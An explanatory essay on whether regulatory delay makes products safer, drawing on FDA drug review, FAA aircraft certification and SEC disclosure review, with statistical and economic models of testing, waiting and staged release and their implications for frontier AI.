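# Regulatory delay as a safety measure: drugs, aircraft, securities and frontier AI

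## What is a gatekeeper's delay, and how could it make a technology safer?

In the United States, a company generally cannot market a new medicine, put a new type of airliner into service or offer shares to the public until a federal agency has acted. A gatekeeper is a body whose permission a company needs before it may sell a product. Gatekeepers are often slow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, says it takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. Whether people are safer when a regulator takes longer now matters for artificial intelligence too, since governments and developers held some AI models back from release in 2026 and there are proposals to make such waits a fixed rule. Drugs, aircraft and securities have a long record to learn from, but "delay" in those fields covers several different activities, and the agencies do not all decide the same thing.

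### What the three regulators decide

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the gatekeeper for medicines. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must include full reports of the studies on the drug's safety and effectiveness. The company runs those studies itself and sends the evidence to the agency, according to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. Every drug carries some risk, so in FDA's *Pre-Approval Safety Review* a drug counts as safe only if its benefits outweigh its risks. A cancer drug that sometimes damages the heart may pass that test even though a headache pill with the same side effect would fail.

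The FAA judges an aircraft's design against a list of requirements, the "certification basis", which the agency settles for that particular aircraft early in the project. The type certificate issued at the end signifies that the design complies with these requirements, according to FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the agency must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The applicant does not have to show that the aircraft is needed.

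The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mostly judges disclosure. Its staff read a selection of filings to check whether companies have told investors what the rules require. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), they do "not evaluate the merits of any transaction", so a company may sell shares in a business with very poor prospects if its documents describe those prospects accurately. The staff send comments, and the company answers them and amends its documents. Once the comments are resolved, the company can ask the Commission to declare the registration effective so the sale can go ahead.

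*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term approval regulation for a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Drugs and aircraft fit that description, but share offerings don't, because nobody tests the business. Any protection investors get from a wait must therefore come from something other than evidence about how the product performs.

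### The parts of a delay

The time between a finished design and general use can include testing, queueing, review, a fixed hold and a staged release. People learn something during some of these stages but not others.

Testing is designed to produce new evidence. A drug is tested in the laboratory, then in animals, then in small groups of people and then in larger ones. In the FAA's outline of aircraft certification, testing is the fifth of seven phases, when inspectors check prototypes and pilots fly them. The first four phases consist largely of filing applications, choosing rules, agreeing on methods and auditing the factory, so flight tests take up only part of a five-to-nine-year certification. For drugs, Carpenter and Ezell find that the main cost of gatekeeping comes from the experiments before the agency's decision rather than from the decision itself.

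Review time runs from the complete application to the regulator's decision. Review doesn't itself expose new patients to the drug, but careful reading can find problems in the data already submitted. *Conducting a Clinical Safety Review of a New Product Application* (2005), the FDA's guidance for its own staff, directs reviewers to examine the deaths, the serious adverse events and the patients who dropped out because of one. They compare the company's narratives with the underlying case records and look for miscoding. For example, an investigator may have written "acute liver failure" for a patient who only had a raised liver enzyme, or a real case may be recorded under a vaguer term. Reviewers also judge whether enough people took the drug at relevant doses. This work matters because companies design most of their later trials to measure effectiveness, so reviewers have to search for signs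 of harm among dozens of possible adverse events. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, points out that the FDA's independent analysis sometimes contradicts the company's.

How well reviewers read a file matters more than how long they keep it. The same FDA instructions describe azaribine, a last-resort drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Several patients developed arterial clots during its development, but the drug won approval because clots were supposedly more common in people with the disease anyway. Soon after it went on sale, doctors saw clots in unusual places, such as the artery of a finger, and the drug left the market. The file already contained the warning, and another year's wait would have added nothing to it, but a large controlled trial might have shown whether the drug caused the clots.

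Queueing, when an application waits for a free reviewer, produces no evidence by itself, but drug trials can continue in the meantime. Under FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators share, a company can usually apply for approval of a long-term medicine with six months of patient data and, in the United States, supply the twelve-month results before approval. Testing and review then overlap, so some of the apparent review time is spent observing patients.

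A hold is a fixed period in which nobody may release or use a finished product, whatever its tests show. It produces evidence only if someone tests the product during that period or if the product is in use somewhere else. In a staged release, the product goes to a small group first and to larger groups as experience accumulates. This produces the most realistic evidence, but it exposes the first users to whatever is wrong with the product.

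The next stage is post-market surveillance, the search for harm once a product is on sale, backed by the power to issue warnings, restrict the product or withdraw it. A regulator could move much of the testing into this period and let people have the product sooner, but firms are slow to do the work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies. A likely reason is that the firm already has the permission it wanted, so the regulator has lost its best means of making it act.

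### Calendar time and exposure

How much we can learn about rare harm from a trial depends on exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could appear. Exposure is counted in patients, flight hours, investors or sessions with an AI model. A simple formula covers the case where no harm has appeared.

Suppose a harm strikes each user independently with probability p. The chance that all n users escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no harm, so we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for any series of more than 30 patients.

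If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers a particular serious reaction, the bound on its rate is 3/3,000, or about 1 in 1,000. If the application then waits another year, the bound doesn't change, because no new patients have taken the drug. If the company instead gives the drug to 3,000 more people, again without a case, the bound falls to 1 in 2,000, whether that takes a month or three years.

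| Patients, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a trial this size shows at least one case, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 33 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

The second row is the usual case for long-term medicines. The 1995 guideline anticipates about 1,500 patients in all, and says trials are not expected to characterise harms that strike fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) likewise accepts that some risks will become apparent only when tens of thousands or even millions of people take the drug. Once a drug is on sale, exposure grows faster than it could in any trial. If a million people start a drug at an even pace over its first year, 30,000 will have started within eleven days.

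A clean record in a small group of patients can be almost worthless as evidence of safety. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) discusses an example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand devised in 1983. An established contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 180 in 10,000, twelve times the old agent's. Even the old agent would cause no serious reactions in nearly four out of five groups of 167 patients.

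Calendar time does matter for harms that develop slowly. According to the 1995 guideline, most adverse events first occur within a few months of starting treatment, but some may appear only after more than six, so regulators want at least 100 patients to take a long-term drug for a full year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the upper bound on the yearly rate is still 3%. With fialuridine, an antiviral, liver failure appeared well after patients had stopped taking it. A harm that takes a year to develop won't show up in a one-month trial, however many patients enroll. But the extra months help only if researchers have patients to follow during that time.

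The formula also rests on assumptions that do not always hold in practice. It assumes that someone is looking for the harm, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* includes the thoroughness of the search among the questions to ask, alongside how many patients took part and for how long. The people in the trial must also resemble later users. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that volunteers often differ from other people, for instance by being more health-conscious. Finally, the harm must be one that would not occur without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller after its approval, calculated that 1,250 patients with no liver events would give a bound of 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such events among these patients,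 so they added a comparison group.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI. If one user finds a way around a model's safeguards and publishes it, everyone else can repeat it the next day, so ten million harmless sessions beforehand are a poor guide to the next one. One of Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about an FDA-style regime for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, is that risks can spread in this way. They think the lack of large samples and well-defined risks is perhaps the most important obstacle.

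### Five ways delay could protect people

Delay might be a by-product of *more testing*. A regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a firm would demand of itself, so firms run more trials, and some bad products fail before anybody can buy them. If gatekeeping protects people this way, harm should fall as the number of patients or flight hours supporting an application rises, and a slower decision on the same evidence should make no difference to harm.

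A gatekeeper can also *watch the product in use elsewhere*. When a medicine reaches one country later than another, the interval is called the drug lag. The longer it lasts, the more foreign patients have taken the medicine before domestic patients are exposed to it. The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe while its American application was still pending. This kind of delay helps only if another country uses the product first and someone there records the harm.

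*Deterrence* would act earlier, on the decision to apply. A firm that expects a long and expensive procedure may drop a product it has private doubts about. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have reason to behave well in front of the regulator because they depend on future approvals, and a good reputation can make approval both likelier and faster. Which products firms drop depends on whether the burden comes from testing or waiting. Testing discourages firms from submitting bad products more than good ones, because bad products are more likely to fail. Waiting takes the same time for every applicant, so it tends to deter those with the thinnest profit margins, whether or not their products are dangerous.

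Other people may use the time *to prepare*. Doctors can learn which patients should avoid a drug, airlines can train crews, investors can read the documents, and software companies can repair flaws before a model that is good at finding them becomes public. This reduces the damage done by each use of the product, even though the product itself is no safer. People can prepare only if they know what is coming and have the means to act on it, so a delay that the developer keeps secret doesn't help them.

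The remaining mechanism is *simple postponement*. If a product would injure 100 people a year, delaying it by a year prevents 100 injuries that year, even if nobody learns or prepares anything. The reduction is permanent if a better product will replace this one on a fixed date, because the delay removes a year of use. If the product's whole commercial life moves back by a year, the same injuries happen later, to other people. In both cases the rate of harm per user is unchanged, and the benefits are put off along with the injuries. When the FDA goes on to approve a drug, it has judged that the benefits outweigh the risks, so by its own assessment postponement alone is a net loss.

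## When is waiting worth what it costs?

A regulator can make the mistake of approving a harmful product or withholding a good one. More evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but while the regulator gathers it, everyone who would have benefited from a good product goes without.

Harmful approvals are much easier to see than harmful delays. A patient injured by an approved drug is identifiable, has a medical record and may sue. When a good drug is stuck in review, some patients die who would have lived with it, but the loss shows up only in statistics, because nobody can say which patients they were and most of them never hear of the drug. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors from a time when approval took 20 months on average, complained that the long process delayed the benefits of new drugs and that some important ones had won approval faster abroad.

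Regulators also have reasons to fear a harmful approval more than a delay. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, argues that a recall cannot repair an agency's reputation, because by then observers have concluded that the agency made a bad decision. Organised patients can counter this caution. In the 1980s and early 1990s, AIDS patients made the harm of waiting very visible, and the FDA sped up its approvals of AIDS drugs.

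How bad it is to approve a drug that doesn't work, compared with rejecting one that does, depends on the disease. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used American data on the damage each disease does to find the threshold that minimises the expected harm from both mistakes combined. In an earlier draft of that paper, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%. A single waiting period for all products would likewise be too long for some and too short for others.

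### Option value

Economists worked out the basic case for waiting in 1974, in papers about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area whose value is still unknown. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases one choice is irreversible. If the government keeps the forest this year, it can still clear it next year, but it can't restore the forest after clearing it.

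OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a simple numerical example of a forest that can be kept or cleared for farming. Clearing it is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain very valuable genetic information, but only 60 if it contains nothing special. Someone who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. In this example, clearing the forest at once has a higher expected value than committing to keep it forever, but waiting has a higher expected value than either.

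Option value is the extra that someone gains by choosing after the information arrives:

option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

E stands for expected value. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the better action. In the second, they pick whichever action looks better on average and can't change it later. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns more can still choose what they would have chosen without the information. It is zero if nothing they might learn would change their choice. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the same formula gives the value of being able to postpone a business investment, and stresses that postponing has value only because the investor learns something in the meantime.

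Waiting can be worthwhile when a mistake would be hard to reverse and useful information is on its way. The option value must also exceed what people lose in the meantime, which may be irreversible too. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming that has already happened can no longer be prevented. Likewise, approving a good drug doesn't help a patient who died while it was under review. Irreversibility is therefore an argument for caution only if the harm from release is harder to undo than the harm from waiting.

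Economists disagree about how far the 1974 result extends. It holds for all-or-nothing choices, but some later papers found cases of partial investment in which people who expect to learn more should commit more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the genuine exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. There is also little evidence on how large option value usually is. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

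### An example over two years

Suppose a product will be useful for two years and has a 10% chance of being harmful. When everyone uses it, it yields a benefit of 10 a year if it is good and −200 a year if it is harmful. After one year of full use, the regulator knows which it is and can withdraw it if it is harmful.

If the regulator releases the product to everyone now, the expected value of the first year is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. In the second year the product is still on sale only if it is good, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. The total is −2, so the regulator would do better to reject the product and get 0.

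Now suppose the regulator holds the product for a year, during which nobody learns anything, and then releases it. The first year yields 0 and the second yields −11. This is worse than releasing the product immediately, because the public runs the same risk a year later and has no time left to benefit if the product turns out to be good.

The result is different if the regulator tests the product during the hold. Let q be the probability that the tests detect the harm in a harmful product. The regulator then releases a harmful product only if the tests miss the harm, so the hold yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 200 = −11 + 20q. This beats rejection only if q is above 0.55, so tests that catch half of all harmful products would not be good enough.

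Finally, the regulator could release the product to 5% of users. The first year then yields 5% of −11, or −0.55. If this small release reveals the answer, the second year yields 9, for a total of 8.45, close to the 9 from a hold with perfect tests.

The ranking changes if the harm is −50 a year instead of −200. The first year of full release then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and the two years together yield 13. Even a perfectly informative hold yields only 9. The information is still useful, but to get it people go without a product for a year when it is worth having on average.

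| Policy | Harm of 200 a year | Harm of 50 a year | Harm of 50 a year, withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone now | −2 | 13 | 8 |
| Hold for a year, learn nothing, release | −11 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold for a year with perfect tests | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Release to 5%, which reveals the answer | 8.45 | 9.2 | 8.95 |

In the last column, the regulator can't withdraw a harmful product, so immediate release exposes people to the harm for two years and yields 8. A perfect hold is now slightly better, although the product is no more dangerous than in the column beside it. But the tests have to be very good. With a harm of 50, a hold yields 4 + 5q, which exceeds 8 only if q is above 0.8.

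Two years is a short life for a product, and immediate release looks better over a longer one. Over ten years, with a harm of 200 and withdrawal after the first year, immediate release yields −11 + 9 × 9 = 70. A hold that reveals nothing yields 61, and one with perfect tests yields 81. The tests now need to catch only 45% of harmful products for the hold to beat immediate release. A perfect hold always beats immediate release by 11, the expected loss in the first year. So if withdrawal works, even a perfect hold is worth imposing only on products that would, on average, do more harm than good before the harmful ones were identified.

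### When a regulator should stop looking

Evidence usually comes in gradually, rather than all at once as in the example, so a regulator has to keep deciding whether it has seen enough. Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, treats approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which the regulator chooses the best time to stop collecting information and act.

Each product in Carpenter's model has a danger μ, the rate at which it harms people. The agency can't observe μ directly. It sees the harm that accumulates in trials over time t:

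X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here z(t) is random noise, and σ measures how strong the noise is. If σ is large, it takes a long time to distinguish a dangerous product from a run of bad luck. The agency begins with a general idea of how dangerous products tend to be, with variance s, and updates it as the results come in. After time t, the variance that remains is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

The remaining variance falls quickly at first and then slowly. If s and σ² are equal and we measure time in years, the first year removes half of the original variance, the second removes another sixth and the third a twelfth. Each further year of delay harms patients about as much as the last, but the agency learns less from it.

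Approval gives the agency a political benefit A, which is larger when many patients want the drug, are organised and lack alternatives. If the agency had nothing left to learn, it would approve any drug whose estimated danger was below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. While it is still learning, it sets a stricter limit and relaxes it towards δA as the uncertainty shrinks. Some drugs therefore have to wait even though their benefits already seem to outweigh their dangers. Waiting again has option value, because the agency regards approval as irreversible and expects more data.

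In the model, the agency decides faster when patients press harder and when it already knows the firm well. A familiar firm can get a quicker decision than an unknown one despite a worse safety record, because the agency has less left to learn about it. Review time therefore depends partly on how dangerous the drug looks and partly on who wants it approved. If drugs with short reviews later cause more or less harm than drugs with long ones, the speed of review may not be the reason.

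Two of Carpenter's assumptions affect the value of delay. The first is that new results keep arriving for as long as the agency waits. If the file is fixed, S(t) stops falling once reviewers have read it. The second is that the agency can't undo an approval, which Carpenter justifies by the damage a withdrawal would do to its reputation. But a withdrawal also protects patients who would otherwise have taken the drug later. An agency that considers its reputation but ignores those patients will tend to delay products for longer than the public interest requires.

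### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds the option of withdrawing a product after release. Before release, tests cost money but the public is not exposed. After release, people learn about the product without paying for tests, perhaps at a different speed, but a bad product does damage in the meantime.

The best policy uses three thresholds for the probability that the product is good, say 30%, 50% and 90%. The regulator approves a new product once the probability reaches 90%, abandons it if the probability falls to 30%, and keeps testing in between. It withdraws a product that is already on sale if the probability falls to 50%. A product with a 70% chance of being good should therefore stay on the market if it is already there, but stay in testing if it isn't. The two cases differ because the regulator can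 gather more information before release without exposing anyone, whereas withdrawal is final in this model and ends the learning.

Private firms won't follow these thresholds on their own. A firm in the model earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would skip the tests, release at once and never withdraw. Liability, which makes the firm pay for harm, is one remedy. If the firm also captures all the benefits of a good product, full liability gives it the same gains and losses as society, so regulators don't need an approval procedure or the delay it causes.

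Liability can discourage useful testing when much of a product's benefit goes to other people. A firm with a vaccine that could end a pandemic earns only a small part of what the vaccine is worth. If it also had to pay for all the harm, it might not test the vaccine. In such cases Henry and colleagues would drop liability and rely on approval and withdrawal, with standards more lenient than the ideal ones so that firms have a reason to keep testing. They think Covid-19 vaccines called for early approval, a quick move to learning after release, and legal protection for the companies. Where the benefits to others are small, they would keep the ideal standards and add some liability to discourage firms from running tests that aren't worthwhile.

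In this theory, delay before release is one tool among several, and the right amount depends on how well the others work. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that drugs on sale are hard to monitor and that this prevents timely withdrawal. Many of drug companies' follow-up studies also remain unfinished. A regulator that can't count on finding harm after release has a stronger case for requiring more tests beforehand.

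### Whether harm shows up with time or with use

So far the regulator has been able to choose how to learn, but it may not have that choice with a new general-purpose technology. Economists who have modelled AI reach opposite conclusions about how fast people should adopt it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour adopting such technologies slowly. In their model, a new technology can spread through every sector and improves faster than the old one. It may also lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should start with the sectors where the potential damage is lowest and speed up as it grows more confident.

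In one numerical example, the initial probability of an eventual disaster is 20%, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if it is coming, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The best policy is then to take about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because rapid growth makes the benefits of the distant future so large that a short delay hardly matters.

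The wait in this example lasts decades because of the numbers chosen. Learning is slow because disasters are slow to appear. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. Early delay also sacrifices almost nothing, because the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one and, at the lower growth rate, is only about 13% more productive after 20 years. Waiting would sacrifice more if the technology were already much more productive on arrival.

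Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover a technology's harms only by using it, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology. Under Gans's assumption, society learns nothing from a year of waiting in which nobody uses the technology, as with the uninformative hold in the two-year example. As long as adoption can be reversed, it can then make sense to release a technology widely even if its expected value in the first year is negative, because the later gains from a good technology will make up for the loss. The product in the example falls just short of justifying immediate release, which would break even if the chance of harm were 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 10.

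Gans compares the two kinds of learning with a case in which the planner expects to learn nothing. Here, an optimist is a planner who would release the technology on current evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How harm comes to light | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster adoption | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
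| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether waiting is worthwhile. A pessimist who can learn only from use may want to release an irreversible technology to a few people, because otherwise they would never find out if they were wrong. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a similar problem with company mergers. Some of the evidence about a merger's effects appears only after it has gone ahead, when undoing it is costly.

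Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread, but they accept that early adoption might help society learn. The disagreement is therefore mostly factual, and the answer could differ from one harm to another. A laboratory can test whether a model will help someone write malicious software. Gans thinks laboratory tests work less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial.

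Staged release seems to offer an alternative to delaying release entirely, and some recent work supports it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide on release or withdrawal. In the model, this approach achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

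But a small release is useful only if it reveals the harm. The 8.45 in the two-year example depends on 5% of users being enough to do that. Under Gans's assumption, a release to 5% of users would have only a 5% chance of exposing a harmful product. Even if nothing went wrong, the regulator would have learned too little to justify wider release, and it would end up with −0.55, which is worse than rejecting the product at the start.

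Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how the harm arises. If it affects each user independently, a trial's ability to detect it depends on the number of users, not their share of the market. Five per cent of ten million people is 500,000, and if none of them were harmed, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below about 1 in 170,000. If the harm arises only when nearly everyone uses the product, even a large trial can miss it. A trial of an AI tutor in a few schools could show whether the pupils learn more, but it couldn't show what happens to exams and university admissions once every pupil has one.

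## Did slower review of new drugs lead to fewer harmful ones?

The change in how quickly the United States approves drugs is close to a test of whether slow review protects people. Until the early 1990s, the FDA typically took more than two years to approve a new drug. Congress then gave the agency deadlines and the money to meet them, and the typical time fell to less than a year. If the long reviews had been preventing harm, the drugs approved since then should have caused more harm. Researchers have looked for that increase and reached different conclusions, partly because they compared different groups of drugs.

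### From the first trial to the decision

Discovering a drug and testing it in the laboratory and in animals can take up to six years, and the three phases of human trials that follow can take up to nine years in total, according to *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF. Phase I tests which doses a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, can tolerate. Phase II tests mainly whether the drug has any effect on the disease, in up to several hundred patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and supplies most of the evidence for approval. The FDA then reviews the drug, which can take more than a year.

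Trials also stop many more drugs than the review does. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite estimates that about 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval, while the FDA approves about 60% of the applications it receives. On those figures, if 100 drugs enter trials, about 17 get as far as an application and 10 reach the market. The trials remove 83 and the review removes 7. (This understates the agency's influence, since companies abandon some drugs because they expect a rejection.)

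The modern procedure for approving drugs dates from the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962. Before then, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe. The proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, which the FDA took to mean at least two. These changes lengthened the process because companies had to run larger trials before applying and the agency could take as long as it liked to review the results.

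By the 1980s, FDA reviews were very long. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs, biologics (medicines made from living cells) and gene and cell therapies that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. Before the 1992 reform, the median time from first application to approval was 26.6 months. Some applications spent part of that time waiting for a reviewer, because the agency was short of money in the late 1980s and had a backlog.

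### The 1992 deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply, and the agency commits to finishing nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatment, and 12 months for the rest, cut to ten after 1997. The agency can meet the deadline by approving the drug or by sending the application back with a list of deficiencies.

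Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that if the FDA missed the deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. The fees also let the agency hire many more people. Its drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

| Period | Median months, priority drugs | Median months, standard drugs | Median months, all drugs |
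|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1992 | 21.6 | 33.5 | 26.6 |
| 1992 to 1997 | 12.1 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| 1997 to 2002 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 12.2 |
| 2002 to 2007 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 10.0 |
| 2007 to 2012 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| 2012 to 2017 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| 2017 to 2022 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.1 |

The figures from Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues include any time a company spent fixing a rejected application, which is why the median for standard reviews stayed well above the deadline for years. Since 2012, the review clock for most new drugs has started only after a 60-day initial check, so the six- and ten-month deadlines now fall about eight and twelve months after submission.

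Faster review helped companies as well as patients. Olson notes in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* that it let companies start selling earlier in a drug's patent life. But a National Academies committee found that the new staff had gone largely into shortening reviews and related work such as meetings with industry. The committee worried that the FDA lacked the resources to detect the risks of new drugs promptly. Any change in harm after 1992 could therefore reflect shorter reviews, more reviewers or weak surveillance of drugs already on sale.

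### Fast reviews compared with slow ones

The simplest approach is to compare drugs approved before and after the reform. A 2014 study in *Health Affairs* did this for 35 years of approvals and found that drugs approved after the 1992 Act were somewhat more likely to be withdrawn or to receive a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label. At up to 16 years of follow-up, the rates were 26.7 per 100 drugs after the Act and 21.2 before it. PharmaTimes' *Safety fears over faster US drug approvals* reported that average approval time had fallen from 34 months to 16. However, a 2005 study by Berndt and colleagues looked only at withdrawals and found that the proportion of drugs withdrawn had not changed.

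The before-and-after comparison is weak because the mix of approved drugs changed. Cancer and immune-system drugs made up 9% of approvals before the Act and 36% after 2012. The FDA also decides which drugs get boxed warnings, so the number of warnings can rise because the agency has become more willing to issue them.

A better approach is to compare individual drugs. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) counted reports of serious adverse reactions to drugs the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001, adjusting for how many people used each drug, how ill they were, how novel the drug was and whether it had been sold abroad first. Drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious reactions, including more deaths. Once Olson adjusted for review speed, the user fees themselves made little difference, so if the Act did increase risk, it did so mainly by making reviews faster.

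Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied almost the same question for drugs launched from 1992 to 2002 and didn't find that faster reviews led to more serious events. In their data, it mattered how novel a drug was and how long patients abroad had already been using it. Two careful analyses of overlapping periods therefore disagree about whether review time has any effect.

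Both teams worked with poor data. The FDA's reporting system collects reports of suspected reactions from manufacturers, doctors and patients. Many reactions go unreported, and a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the reaction. A widely used drug also generates more reports than a rarely used one that is equally dangerous, so the answer depends heavily on how well the researchers estimated use.

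Better data wouldn't change the fact that drugs aren't assigned to fast or slow reviews at random, and doubtful ones take longer. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, a study of first applications from 2000 to 2012, found that only half were approved on the first attempt. Those approved later took a median of 435 more days. Some of the deficiencies in the applications concerned safety, while others concerned effectiveness, manufacturing or the label.

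A made-up example shows how the comparison can mislead. Suppose the FDA takes eight months to approve each of 80 drugs that raise no safety concerns, and 5% of them later prove harmful. It takes 20 months to approve each of 20 drugs that show a worrying signal, and uses the extra time to correct their doses and warnings. This lowers the share that prove harmful from 30%, which it would have been after an eight-month review, to 15%. The slowly reviewed drugs are still three times as likely to prove harmful as the others, even though the longer review halved that likelihood.

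In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed 560 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 and recorded when the agency first took a safety action, defined as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety communication. Among 260 of the later approvals, drugs reviewed for more than 400 days reached their first safety action in about a sixth of the time that the others took. Reviewers probably took longer over those drugs because they had seen something that worried them. The long review itself is unlikely to have made the drugs more dangerous.

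Selection can also make fast reviews look bad. Priority drugs get a shorter deadline, and they tend to be new kinds of treatment for seriously ill people, who would have more bad outcomes however long the review took. Olson, and separately Grabowski and Wang, tried to allow for this by controlling for novelty, but they couldn't control for anything unrecorded, such as a reviewer's private doubts about a drug.

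### Approvals just before a deadline

Comparing drugs approved at different points before a review deadline avoids part of this problem. In a ten-month review, a drug approved in the ninth or tenth month has been reviewed for longer than one approved in the seventh. The later drug should be at least as safe if time alone protects patients, but drugs approved just before the deadline should be less safe if rushing to meet it causes harm.

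Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that those drugs did worse. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the result in the same journal, saying there were errors in the data. In 2012, Carpenter and a different team published an analysis that covered a longer period.

They first checked whether the deadlines had changed the agency's behaviour, using 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, it had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the Act. For standard drugs, the peak first came in the twelfth month and moved when the deadline was changed to ten months, which would be hard to explain by anything about the drugs themselves.

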